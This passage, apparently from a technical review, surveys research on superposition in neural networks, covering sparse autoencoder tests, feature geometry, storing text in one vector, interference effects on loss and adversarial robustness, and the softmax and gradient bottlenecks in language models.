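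This test is demanding because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical cross-talk is about 0.45, almost half the signal. With 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Google's Gemma 2 2B, it would be about 0.26. But TopK succeeded in the first setting, so the directions could be found, and the other autoencoders reconstructed the vectors fairly well without finding them.

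Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with restricted versions. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It did nearly as well as the unrestricted version:

- It explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent.
- A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a second one used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were 88 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent.
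- In a test of targeted editing, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn 37 degrees, which is a lot in 2,304 dimensions. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.67, so the restricted autoencoder could have learned a good deal about the model's features. When the researchers froze the decoder directions completely, the explained variance fell to 58 percent and the editing score to around 0.6.

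Even the frozen version matched the unrestricted one on some tests of whether a single latent can identify a topic, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this happens because, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any topic by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. The criticism is serious for counting features, because these scores are the usual reason for believing that each latent corresponds to a feature of the model.

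### Features that are not single directions

Other objections concern what counts as one feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need several dimensions, and found that the days of the week and the months of the year form circles. If the seven weekdays point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. An autoencoder could assign them seven latents, or more if it had latents to spare, but the circle could equally be described as a single two-dimensional feature. The paper therefore restates superposition to allow features with several dimensions. This changes the count, but many such planes could still overlap.

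The circle may not be the right description. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) asks whether vectors that lie between two weekdays represent something between those days or have merely been shifted by the surrounding text. To distinguish these explanations, the paper replaced the weekday at the end of each passage with each of the seven in turn, leaving the rest unchanged.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) offers a rival account of how models hold so many features. It identifies features by whether particular coordinates of the hidden vector are positive or negative. In models with 2,560 to 5,120 dimensions, it found tens to hundreds of thousands of features, with a median of 15 to 106 coordinates per feature. It argues that there are so many possible sign patterns that models needn't rely on nearly perpendicular directions. It also found almost no statistical dependence between pairs of coordinates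 in real models (less than 0.006 bits), whereas coordinates in toy models with superposition clearly depended on one another.

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because the sign-pattern account also finds more features than dimensions. Counting how many coordinates match a pattern amounts to taking the dot product of the signs with a list of +1s, −1s and 0s, and the lists for different features overlap. Superposition also predicts weak dependence between coordinates on a large scale. With a million equally common, independent features along random directions, two coordinates would typically have a correlation of about 0.001, far too small to reach 0.006 bits. Toy models store a few dozen features in a small space, so their coordinates depend on each other much more strongly.

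### Readable, steerable and used

A hidden vector can contain information that no later layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers trained probes between 2016 and 2019 to read syntax, sentence length and much else from hidden vectors. It warns that researchers still need to be careful about what they infer from finding such information.

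Shi and colleagues distinguish several claims that are easily confused. A decoder may recover a feature's value even if no one has found the feature's own direction. Replacing the hidden vector with an autoencoder's reconstruction may preserve the model's behaviour even if the model computes that behaviour differently. Showing that the model uses a feature requires changing the feature and seeing the behaviour change as expected. The strongest test of an explanation is whether it predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to construct it.

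Some features pass the intervention test. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day falls a certain number of days after another. Templeton and colleagues adjusted latents in Claude, and its behaviour changed in ways that matched the names they had given those latents. These results are much better evidence than a description that merely fits the texts.

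But interventions also need controls. Korznikov and colleagues used an editing test in which, for example, a model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The test copies latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and training chooses which ones to copy. With tens of thousands of directions available, a well-chosen group can produce the edit even if the model doesn't use any of the individual directions. Similarly, steering can work even if the chosen direction only partly overlaps with the right one.

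Successfully steering a few latents is also weak evidence about the millions of others. To show by intervention that a model holds more than d features, researchers would have to change more than d of them separately and find that each change had its own effect without altering the others.

### A whole text in one vector

Experiments that store tokens rather than features show how much one vector can hold. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a trainable vector in front of a text, froze the language model, and adjusted the vector until the model predicted each token from the vector and the tokens before it. A vector of 4,096 numbers was enough for Llama 3.1 8B to predict texts of up to 1,568 tokens with more than 99 percent accuracy. With randomly chosen words, the limit was 792 tokens. *Memory Tokens* (2025) independently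 reported the same effect in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models.

At 16 bits per number, the vector contains 65,536 bits, enough for about 3,860 arbitrary tokens from Llama's vocabulary. The texts used far fewer, because the model can predict much of ordinary English without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that the vector supplied about 4,900 bits for passages from books and 4,500 for random words. The vector takes up more space on disk than the text. Still, 4,900 bits is over three times the 1,470 needed to specify which 100 of a million features are active.

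The result doesn't show that a linear readout could recover the tokens. The model uses all its layers to produce the text, and in normal generation it also takes each token it has already produced as input. An experiment with a smaller Llama-based model rules out a linear readout more directly. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same 64-token text from different random starts. The vectors pointed in widely different directions, and moving in a straight line from one to another always produced errors along the way.

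A linear decoder, which scores each token with a fixed dot product and picks the highest score, could not be right at both ends of the line and wrong in between. If the correct token scores highest at both ends, its margin over every other token is positive at both ends. The margin at any point in between is a weighted average of those two margins, so it is also positive, and the decoder picks the correct token there too.

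Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, found that the model can produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass, without its earlier output as input. They gave it one trained vector followed by many copies of a second one. Copies of a single vector failed even on two-token texts. They also report that the vectors that produce a given text form connected regions, which they explored along curved paths. But *CoRoVA* (2025), a paper on code completion, found that slightly changing a vector of Kuratov's kind often produced completely different text, and its attempt to train a network to generate such vectors failed.

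The figure of 1,568 tokens also depends on correcting the model's mistakes as it generates text. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that vectors with 99.96 percent accuracy under these corrections averaged only 40 percent when Llama 3.1 8B had to continue from its own output, because an early mistake disrupts everything after it. They therefore added one token at a time and required perfect reconstruction at every stage. Their vectors held an average of 1,438 tokens, or 1,697 with a better optimization method.

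How much a vector holds depends heavily on the network that reads it. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B and briefly retrained it, the average number of tokens a vector held fell from 1,438 to 97. With two layers the average was 184, and with four it was 400. The vector had 4,096 dimensions in every case.

The vectors were also of little use for anything except reproducing the text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62 percent with the passage alone. Adding a vector that encoded the passage before the text lowered the score to 41 percent, even though the original words were still in the input. Preventing the first several layers from attending to the vector restored the score, but the model could then no longer reconstruct the text.

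## What interference costs a trained network

A network that stores features along overlapping directions can filter out much of the interference, but not all of it. The remaining interference adds to the network's prediction error and can let an attacker change its answer with a tiny change to the input. Overlap also creates useless connections between features, which make the network harder to understand and edit.

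### Prediction loss

Larger language models predict text better. A model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss falls roughly as a power of the model's size, a pattern known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference explains much of this pattern.

The squared overlap between vectors spread evenly over d dimensions averages about 1/d. Suppose only feature j is active, with value v. The readout of an unrelated feature i should be zero but is (wᵢ · wⱼ)v, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two features' vectors. This gives a squared error of about v²/d on average. A negative bias and a ReLU can remove much of this error, but the bias has to be about as large as a typical overlap, 1/√d, so the remaining squared error still shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Doubling the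 width d should therefore halve the loss.

This assumes the network stores every feature. If it instead gives the d most frequent features a dimension each and ignores the rest, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, that total is roughly proportional to 1/d^(α−1), provided the number of features, n, is much larger than d. At α = 1.5, doubling d cuts the loss by only 29 percent.

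To compare weak and strong superposition, Liu and colleagues trained toy models on 10,240 features, with an average of one active at a time, at widths d from 8 to 1,024. Ordinary weight decay made the networks ignore rare features. Negative weight decay, which pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, made the networks store nearly all the features. They tried feature frequencies that fell exponentially, linearly and as a power of the rank. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d for all three. The loss was higher at the same width with weak superposition, and it followed a power law only if the frequencies did.

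The 1/d rule failed when a few features were much more common than the rest. In smaller networks with strong superposition, the exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the loss fell faster than 1/d once α exceeded 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this exponent but did not derive it. Guo and colleagues later studied networks that weren't forced to store every feature, and found that the loss fell as 1/d only above the critical width.

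Language models minimize the loss on the next token, not a squared error, so the argument needs another step. Liu and colleagues take the simplest case, in which the final hidden vector has length 1 and points exactly along the correct token's output vector. If every output vector has length s, the correct token scores s. Another token j scores scⱼ, where cⱼ is the cosine between its output vector and the correct one. Summing over the n − 1 wrong tokens, the loss is

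ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(scⱼ − s)) ≈ e^(−s) [(n − 1) + s Σⱼ cⱼ + (s²/2) Σⱼ cⱼ²]

The approximation holds if each scⱼ is small and the correct token gets most of the probability. The first term does not depend on the width d. In the second term, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel. The third term contains the squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/d.

The third term can be very small. With 32,000 tokens, 4,096 dimensions and s = 12, the first term contributes about 0.2 to the loss and the third about 0.0035. The derivation gives an exponent but doesn't establish how much of a real model's loss comes from interference.

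Liu and colleagues then measured open models from four families (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between output vectors averaged roughly 1/d. They fitted the formula C/d^a + L₀ to the losses, with a separate constant L₀ for each model family and test dataset, and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06.

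These exponents are close to 1, but they don't show that interference is the cause. Shi and colleagues object that the study treated tokens as the features and examined only the output layer, although the loss depends on every layer. Squared overlaps of about 1/d are also weak evidence, because random vectors have them too. The wider models in these families usually have more layers, so the fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They argue that the losses due to width and depth should shrink at similar rates in well-proportioned models, and they expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. A stronger test, which Shi and colleagues suggest, would check whether measured interference predicts changes in the loss when the width or the feature frequencies change.

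### How small overlaps add up

On ordinary inputs, few features are active and their overlaps have mixed signs, so the interference partly cancels. An attacker can choose an input for which it doesn't cancel. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that a person would still give the same answer but the network gives a different one.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the readout of feature t and can add a small amount δᵢ to the value of each feature i. The readout changes by the sum of all the terms δᵢ(wᵢ · wₜ). If the list of changes has a fixed length η, the best choice is to make each δᵢ proportional to the overlap wᵢ · wₜ. Every term is then positive, and the readout rises by

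η √(Σᵢ (wᵢ · wₜ)²) ≈ η √(n/d)

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, an attacker can raise the readout by about 1.6 with a change of length 0.1, which alters a typical feature by only 0.0001. A random change of the same length would typically shift the readout by 0.0016. The calculation assumes the attacker can adjust every feature separately and in either direction. An attacker who controls only pixels or words has fewer options.

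Elhage and colleagues found this effect in their toy model. They used the weights to calculate the best attack on each feature, with the attack's length limited to a tenth of the average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between the two. With a more standard attack, which follows the gradient of the loss, vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. In that arrangement each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has fewer small overlaps to combine. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the pattern of overlaps affects vulnerability, as well as the number of features.

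### Attacks on classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could calculate both the best attack and the correct answer for the attacked input. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. The network compresses the inputs into d dimensions with a linear map, h = Ex, and scores each class c as w_c · h. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

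The input change of a given length that most raises the score of class b relative to class a is proportional to Eᵀ(w_b − w_a). In the trained networks, the inputs for class c had directions close to w_c, so this attack changes them in proportion to w_c · (w_b − w_a). If the class directions are perpendicular, this is zero for every class except a and b, so the attack can only lower the inputs for a and raise those for b. Once this changes the network's answer, it has changed the correct answer too. If the directions overlap, the attack can also use the inputs for unrelated classes.

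The attacks that a standard gradient search found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. When the network had a dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. With more classes per dimension, the share of inputs that the network classified correctly under attack fell steeply:

| Width of the network | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
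| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

These figures also include mistakes the network would make without an attack, so they can be below 100 percent even when no attack succeeds.

Adding dimensions changes the overlaps and also reduces how much the network has to compress its inputs. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

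The formula also explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. The formula depends only on the dot products between directions, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks, even if one is a rotated copy of the other. When the inputs were independent, different training runs produced different arrangements, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. This rose to 98 percent when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

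The results for image classifiers are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of networks that sort pictures into ten classes. When the layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. But Shi and colleagues point out that resistance to attack stayed low at every width, so giving every class its own dimension did not protect these networks. The attacks could exploit overlaps in earlier layers or weaknesses unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

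### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If overlap makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks might reduce the overlap. The usual method is adversarial training, which mixes attacked examples with ordinary ones. It lowered the number of features per dimension in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposes that robust training reduces superposition by making a network drop features that small changes can easily erase, which leaves fewer features to share the space. Elimadi tested this in the same toy model, where 30 of the 100 features had values of up to 6 and the other 70 had values of up to 0.2. Robust training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. At two of those levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features.

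The test made this outcome likely. The attacks could be up to a tenth as long as the average input. In these data that is a length of roughly 1, several times the largest value a weak feature could have. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from a range in which robust training consistently dropped more features. The result supports the claim that robust training discards features too weak to survive an attack, but it doesn't show what happens to features that are fragile for other reasons.

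In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that robust training can also increase the number of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on image classifiers and calculated each latent's share of the total activation. They counted features by taking the exponential of the entropy of these shares, so latents that are rarely or weakly active add little to the count. Four latents with equal shares count as four features, but if one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, together they count as about 1.2.

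Robust training as much as doubled the number of features when networks had two classes to distinguish, but cut it by up to 60 percent when they had ten. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them even on ten-class problems. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, early layers lost up to half their features and the last layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity resist attacks by adding features, while those without it have to drop some.

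The toy results fit this account, because a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions has no spare capacity. The ResNet-18 evidence is harder to reconcile with it, because Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed more robust versions of the network more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Neither study measured overlap directly. Other changes in the network could improve the reconstruction, and Bereska and colleagues' count depends on the autoencoder's size and settings, so they recommend it mainly for comparing networks. A higher count also doesn't necessarily mean more overlap, since a layer with enough dimensions can represent each new feature in a perpendicular direction.

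### Interference weights

Once researchers have found the features in two layers, they can use the weights between the layers to calculate an effective weight for each pair of features, which measures how strongly the feature in the first layer affects the one in the second. Overlap makes most of these effective weights nonzero, even between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unwanted ones interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Interference weights affect the network's output, but the network would do as well or better without them.

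In the toy model, the effective weight from input j to output i is wᵢ · wⱼ. The network is meant to copy each input to its own output, so ideally these weights would be 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For the three directions at 120 degrees, three weights of 1 do the copying and six weights of −1/2 are interference. With 100 features, there are 100 useful weights and 9,900 that should ideally be 0.

Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2 percent of the time, and stopped the training early. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than a small threshold. They then trained a second network from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Longer training gave the interference weights more structure, though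 they still didn't match between the two networks.

In this example, a researcher could find the real weights by keeping the largest ones. That may not work in a language model. Earlier research at Anthropic on a one-layer model found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, whose real and interference weights appeared to overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with 128 features in 16 dimensions, using a harder task in which each output depends on a random combination of inputs. Any cutoff would then discard some real weights or keep some interference. However, the overlap didn't survive full training in any version of the task they tried.

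Removing weights one at a time is also too slow for large models, because ten million features in each layer give 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore tried signs that a weight is real that are faster to compute, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has an effect. These shortcuts looked promising, judged by how much of the network's performance the selected weights account for. Comparing two training runs is another option, but it requires a second model and a way to match its features to those of the first.

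The problem is much smaller for a single input. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how the features active on one input affect one another and the output. If 100 of a million features are active in each layer, the graph has at most 10,000 connections between any two layers, compared with a trillion in a map covering every input. Any interference among the active features belongs in the graph, because it contributed to that output. In the full map, most connections could be interference. Olah and colleagues say this may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole network from its weights, and they designed attribution graphs largely to avoid it.

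Whether to discard interference weights depends on what a researcher is studying. They would clutter a description of what the network has learned to do, but someone investigating an adversarial example would need them, since attacks may work through these weights. Olah and colleagues think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore them, but aren't fully convinced and ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

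### Editing one feature without disturbing others

A researcher who has identified an interference weight can't delete it separately, because it has no parameter of its own. The 10,000 effective weights in the 100-feature example come from 2,000 trained numbers, the coordinates of 100 vectors in 20 dimensions. Removing the overlap between w₁ and w₂ means moving at least one of them, which generally changes its overlaps with the other 98 vectors too.

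Editing a hidden vector has similar side effects. Adding αw₁, a multiple of feature 1's direction, raises the readout of feature 1 by α, but it also changes the readout of every other feature j by α(wⱼ · w₁). With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions and α = 1, the typical side effect is 0.016, which matters only for readouts close to a threshold. With α = 10 it is 0.16, as large as the cross-talk that caused about 690 false alarms in the earlier example with a hundred active features.

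An edit can leave chosen features unchanged. The researcher subtracts from w₁ the part that lies in the space spanned by the directions to protect, then lengthens the remainder until it again raises feature 1 by the intended amount. If the directions are random, protecting m features makes the edit longer by a factor of about 1/√(1 − m/d). In 4,096 dimensions, protecting 1,000 features makes the edit only 1.15 times as long. Protecting 4,000 makes it 6.5 times as long, which raises the typical side effect on each unprotected feature from 0.016 to about 0.1. If the protected directions span all 4,096 dimensions, nothing is left of w₁, so no such edit exists.

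The researcher therefore has to decide which features to protect. The angles between stored directions are a poor guide if later layers read along different directions. Some side effects are also desirable. For example, an edit that stopped "December" from raising the readout for "Christmas" would remove a correlation that the network trained on Wikipedia text had learned.

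## Choosing one token or document among many

Interference changes the value of a readout, but it doesn't always change the decision based on that value. To predict the next token, a language model only has to give the right token a higher score than every other token. With exact arithmetic, this takes far fewer dimensions than recovering feature values.

### Tokens on a circle

Suppose n output vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, so that token i has the vector wᵢ = (cos(2πi/n), sin(2πi/n)). If the hidden vector h equals wᵢ, token i scores 1, its two neighbours score cos(2π/n), which is slightly less, and all other tokens score lower still. Two dimensions are therefore enough to give any token the highest score, however many tokens there are.

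The margin is the gap between the score of the right token and that of the best wrong one. On the circle it is

1 − cos(2π/n) ≈ 2π²/n²

For 50,000 tokens, this gap is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the scores of the right token and its two neighbours all round to exactly 1.

A longer hidden vector h does not help, because it multiplies the scores and the gaps between them by the same factor. To give the right token 99 percent of the probability after softmax, h would need a length of about 670 million. The right token's margin would then be about 5, but 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 64 apart, too coarse to represent it. An error of 0.00006 in h can also give a neighbouring token the highest score.

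The margin grows quickly with the number of dimensions. On a sphere in three dimensions, 50,000 vectors can have a margin of about 0.00015, which 32-bit numbers can represent but the usual 16-bit formats cannot. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions are so close to perpendicular that the margin is about 0.9, and an error in h must have length at least about 0.67 to change which token scores highest. So the number of dimensions needed to choose among n tokens depends mostly on how large a margin the choice requires.

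### Tokens that can never win

Some arrangements of output vectors prevent a token from ever having the highest score on its own, even with exact arithmetic. Suppose tokens A, B and C have the one-dimensional output vectors −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −h, 0 and h. C scores highest when h is positive, and A scores highest when h is negative. When h is zero, all three tie, so B never scores higher than both of the others.

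The same happens in any number of dimensions if one output vector is a weighted average of others. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If all the output vectors are different but have the same length, every token can score highest, because it does so when h points along its own vector.

The problem is rare in practice. Researchers checked 7 language models and 143 translation models, and only 13, all translation models, had tokens that could never receive the highest score. These tokens were infrequent and mostly noise.

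### The softmax bottleneck

Even if every token can be the most probable, a model cannot produce every probability distribution. In the example with A, B and C, softmax gives them probabilities proportional to e⁻ʰ, 1 and eʰ, so the square of B's probability equals the product of the other two. The model cannot give A and C a probability of one half each, because making them equal requires h = 0, which gives B a probability of one third.

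*Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) describes this problem in models such as GPT-2. A single hidden vector cannot be close to the output vectors of all the plausible next words if other words' vectors lie between them.

The general limit comes from Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, who treated language modelling as a problem about the rank of a table. The table has a row for each context, meaning the text so far, and a column for each possible next token. The argument has three steps:

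1. Let the rows of H be the hidden vectors for all the contexts, and let the rows of W be the output vectors of all the tokens. The table of scores is HWᵀ, which has rank at most d.
2. The logarithm of a token's softmax probability is its score minus a number that is the same for every token in that context. Subtracting one number from a whole row can raise the rank of the table by at most 1, so the model's log probabilities have rank at most d + 1.
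3. If the true log probabilities have a rank above d + 1, the model must be wrong about at least one context. This holds however powerful its other layers are.

In a model with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the log probabilities satisfy the same 27,903 independent linear equations in every context. With A, B and C there is just one such equation, in which the log probability of B equals the average of the other two.

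Yang and colleagues could not measure the rank of the true table, because nobody knows the true probabilities. They conjectured that the rank is high because the next word depends on context in many subtle ways. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history.

Their remedy, a mixture of softmaxes, computes several hidden vectors for each context, applies softmax to each and averages the resulting probabilities. The logarithm of this average is not a linear function of the scores, so the rank limit no longer applies. Averaging the hidden vectors before the softmax would produce a single hidden vector again, so the limit would remain.

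On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the mixture lowered a recurrent network's perplexity (e to the power of the average loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Models at the time typically had a few hundred dimensions, so the limit was much tighter than it is today. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as partly limiting what models can express in practice.

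### Getting the likely tokens right

The rank argument concerns exact equality for every token, including those with a probability of one in a billion. A table with a very high rank can still be close to a low-rank table, so the argument does not show that the errors are large.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proved that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision. If the token vectors lie on a circle and h points along wᵢ, lengthening h from zero raises the probability of token i smoothly from 1/n towards 1. The most likely of n tokens always has a probability of at least 1/n, so some length gives the right value. But with 50,000 tokens, the margins on the circle are too small for a real computer.

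Basri and Jacobs (2026) extended this to several tokens in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*. They showed that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, and confirmed this in experiments with random and trained matrices. The online post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* outlines the proof, which is to choose a hidden vector that gives all the selected tokens the same score, then show that every other token probably scores lower.

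For a rough estimate, suppose 32,000 tokens have random unit output vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and we want 100 of them to score exactly 1. The shortest hidden vector that achieves this is about 10.1 long. The other tokens' scores are then typically about 10.1/64, or 0.16, in size, and the highest is about 0.63. The chosen tokens lead by about 0.37, so lengthening the hidden vector gives them nearly all the probability. Small adjustments to their scores can then set any desired proportions among them. By the same estimate, the method works for up to about 240 tokens.

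A trained network may not be able to find such a hidden vector, because the calculation requires inverting a different matrix for each set of tokens. The author of the post considers this implausible and trained a small ReLU network on a similar task, spreading probability evenly over a random set of tokens. The network's solution closely resembled a Bloom filter, a method for testing whether an item belongs to a set:

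1. Each token has its own small random group of coordinates.
2. The network switches on every coordinate that belongs to at least one of the chosen tokens.
3. A token gets the highest score if all the coordinates in its group are on.

Every chosen token passes this test. Another token passes only if the chosen tokens' coordinates include all of its own. If each of 32,000 tokens has 28 of 4,096 coordinates and 100 tokens are chosen, an ideal Bloom filter lets in a wrong token for about one in 10,000 such sets. When the trained network made this mistake, it split the probability equally among the chosen tokens and the wrong one. The author has no evidence that language models use this method.

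### Fitting the training data

A study of real text also suggests that the rank limit causes only a small part of the error. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) counted how often each token followed a given context in the training data. An unrestricted model would minimize its training loss by predicting these frequencies. Izzo compared them with the predictions of the Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters.

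To test the rank limit alone, Izzo then let an optimizer choose any hidden and output vectors for about 84,000 contexts. The vectors had 2,560 dimensions, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The resulting predictions were far closer to the observed frequencies than those of even the largest trained model. For these contexts, the rank limit therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the models and the data.

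The result may not hold for all text. The models made about 300 billion predictions in training, but the optimizer had to fit only 84,000 contexts, with a separate hidden vector for each. Izzo notes that these contexts occur about 254 billion times in the training data, though repeating a context does not add a row to the table. It is an open question whether the fit would remain as good with many more contexts.

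### The output layer as a gradient bottleneck

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does more harm during training. A network learns by backpropagation, which computes how the loss would change with each score and passes this gradient back through the layers. For each token, the gradient with respect to its score is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. The hidden vector has only d coordinates, so the earlier layers receive these n numbers compressed into d.

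The tokens A, B and C give an extreme example. Suppose h = 0, so that each has a probability of one third, and the correct token is B. The gradient with respect to the three scores is (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). Multiplying each token's number by its output vector and adding the results gives −1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0. The earlier layers therefore receive a gradient of zero, even though the model gives B a probability of only one third.

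In trained models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, Godey and Artzi found that the output layer removed a component 95 to 99 percent as long as the full gradient. The remaining component is perpendicular to the removed one, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is still 14 to 31 percent as long as the full gradient. These losses are roughly what one would expect from the ratio of dimensions to tokens, since projecting a vector from 49,152 dimensions onto a random 4,096-dimensional subspace would also remove a component about 96 percent as long as the vector. Godey and Artzi point out that a well-chosen subspace could keep much more, because a relatively small number of directions contains 50 to 70 percent of the signal.

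The lost part also contains only score changes that no small change in the hidden vector could make. In the example, no value of h would make B win. Only a change to the output vectors could do that, and they still receive the full gradient. But the output vectors can't make every useful change either. To first order, the change to the table of scores in one training step has rank at most 2d, with at most d from the hidden vectors and d from the output vectors. Godey and Artzi proved that under mild conditions the ideal change has a rank close to n.

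To measure the effect on training, they built eight models that differed only in the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. Each model had six layers, a width of 4,096, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and trained on about 11 billion tokens of web text. The model with rank 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with rank 32 after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times faster. Even going from rank 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average score on other tests by 0.55 points.

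This experiment doesn't separate training problems from the softmax bottleneck, since an output layer of rank 32 also restricts which distributions the model can represent. The low rank also forces output vectors to overlap more, and Liu and colleagues linked greater overlap to higher loss.

Godey and Artzi therefore designed SpamLang, a language in which representing the answer is easy. Each text repeats one random token, so the model only has to copy the previous token, and two dimensions are enough in principle. They trained models with 576 dimensions on 41 million tokens of SpamLang. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 tokens the models did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried.

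As the vocabulary grew, the model also trained on fewer examples of each token, from about 40,000 on average with 1,024 tokens to about 300 with 131,072. This could account for some of the difficulty, and a test that kept the number of examples per token fixed would show how much.

A mixture of softmaxes wouldn't remove this bottleneck, because the gradient still passes through a hidden vector with d coordinates. Godey and Artzi also tried making the output vectors more perpendicular, penalizing misaligned updates, and sending the gradient back through a different matrix, but all three slowed training.

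### Retrieving groups of documents

Search systems based on embeddings choose among documents in much the same way, and so does attention when it looks up an earlier token. An embedding model turns each document into a vector in advance, then turns the query into a vector when it arrives. The system returns the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector. A query can have several relevant documents, and each of them has to outscore every irrelevant one.

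Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions are necessary if every possible group of k documents must be the correct result of some query. They take all vectors to have length 1 and require each relevant document to outscore each irrelevant one by at least 2γ. The proof compares the queries for two different groups, S and T:

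1. Pick a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. The query vector for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query vector for T scores j at least 2γ above i.
2. Adding these inequalities gives (u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ, where u stands for query vectors and v for document vectors. Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes limits the number of groups to (1 + 1/γ)^d.

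The number of groups is C(n, k), so

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

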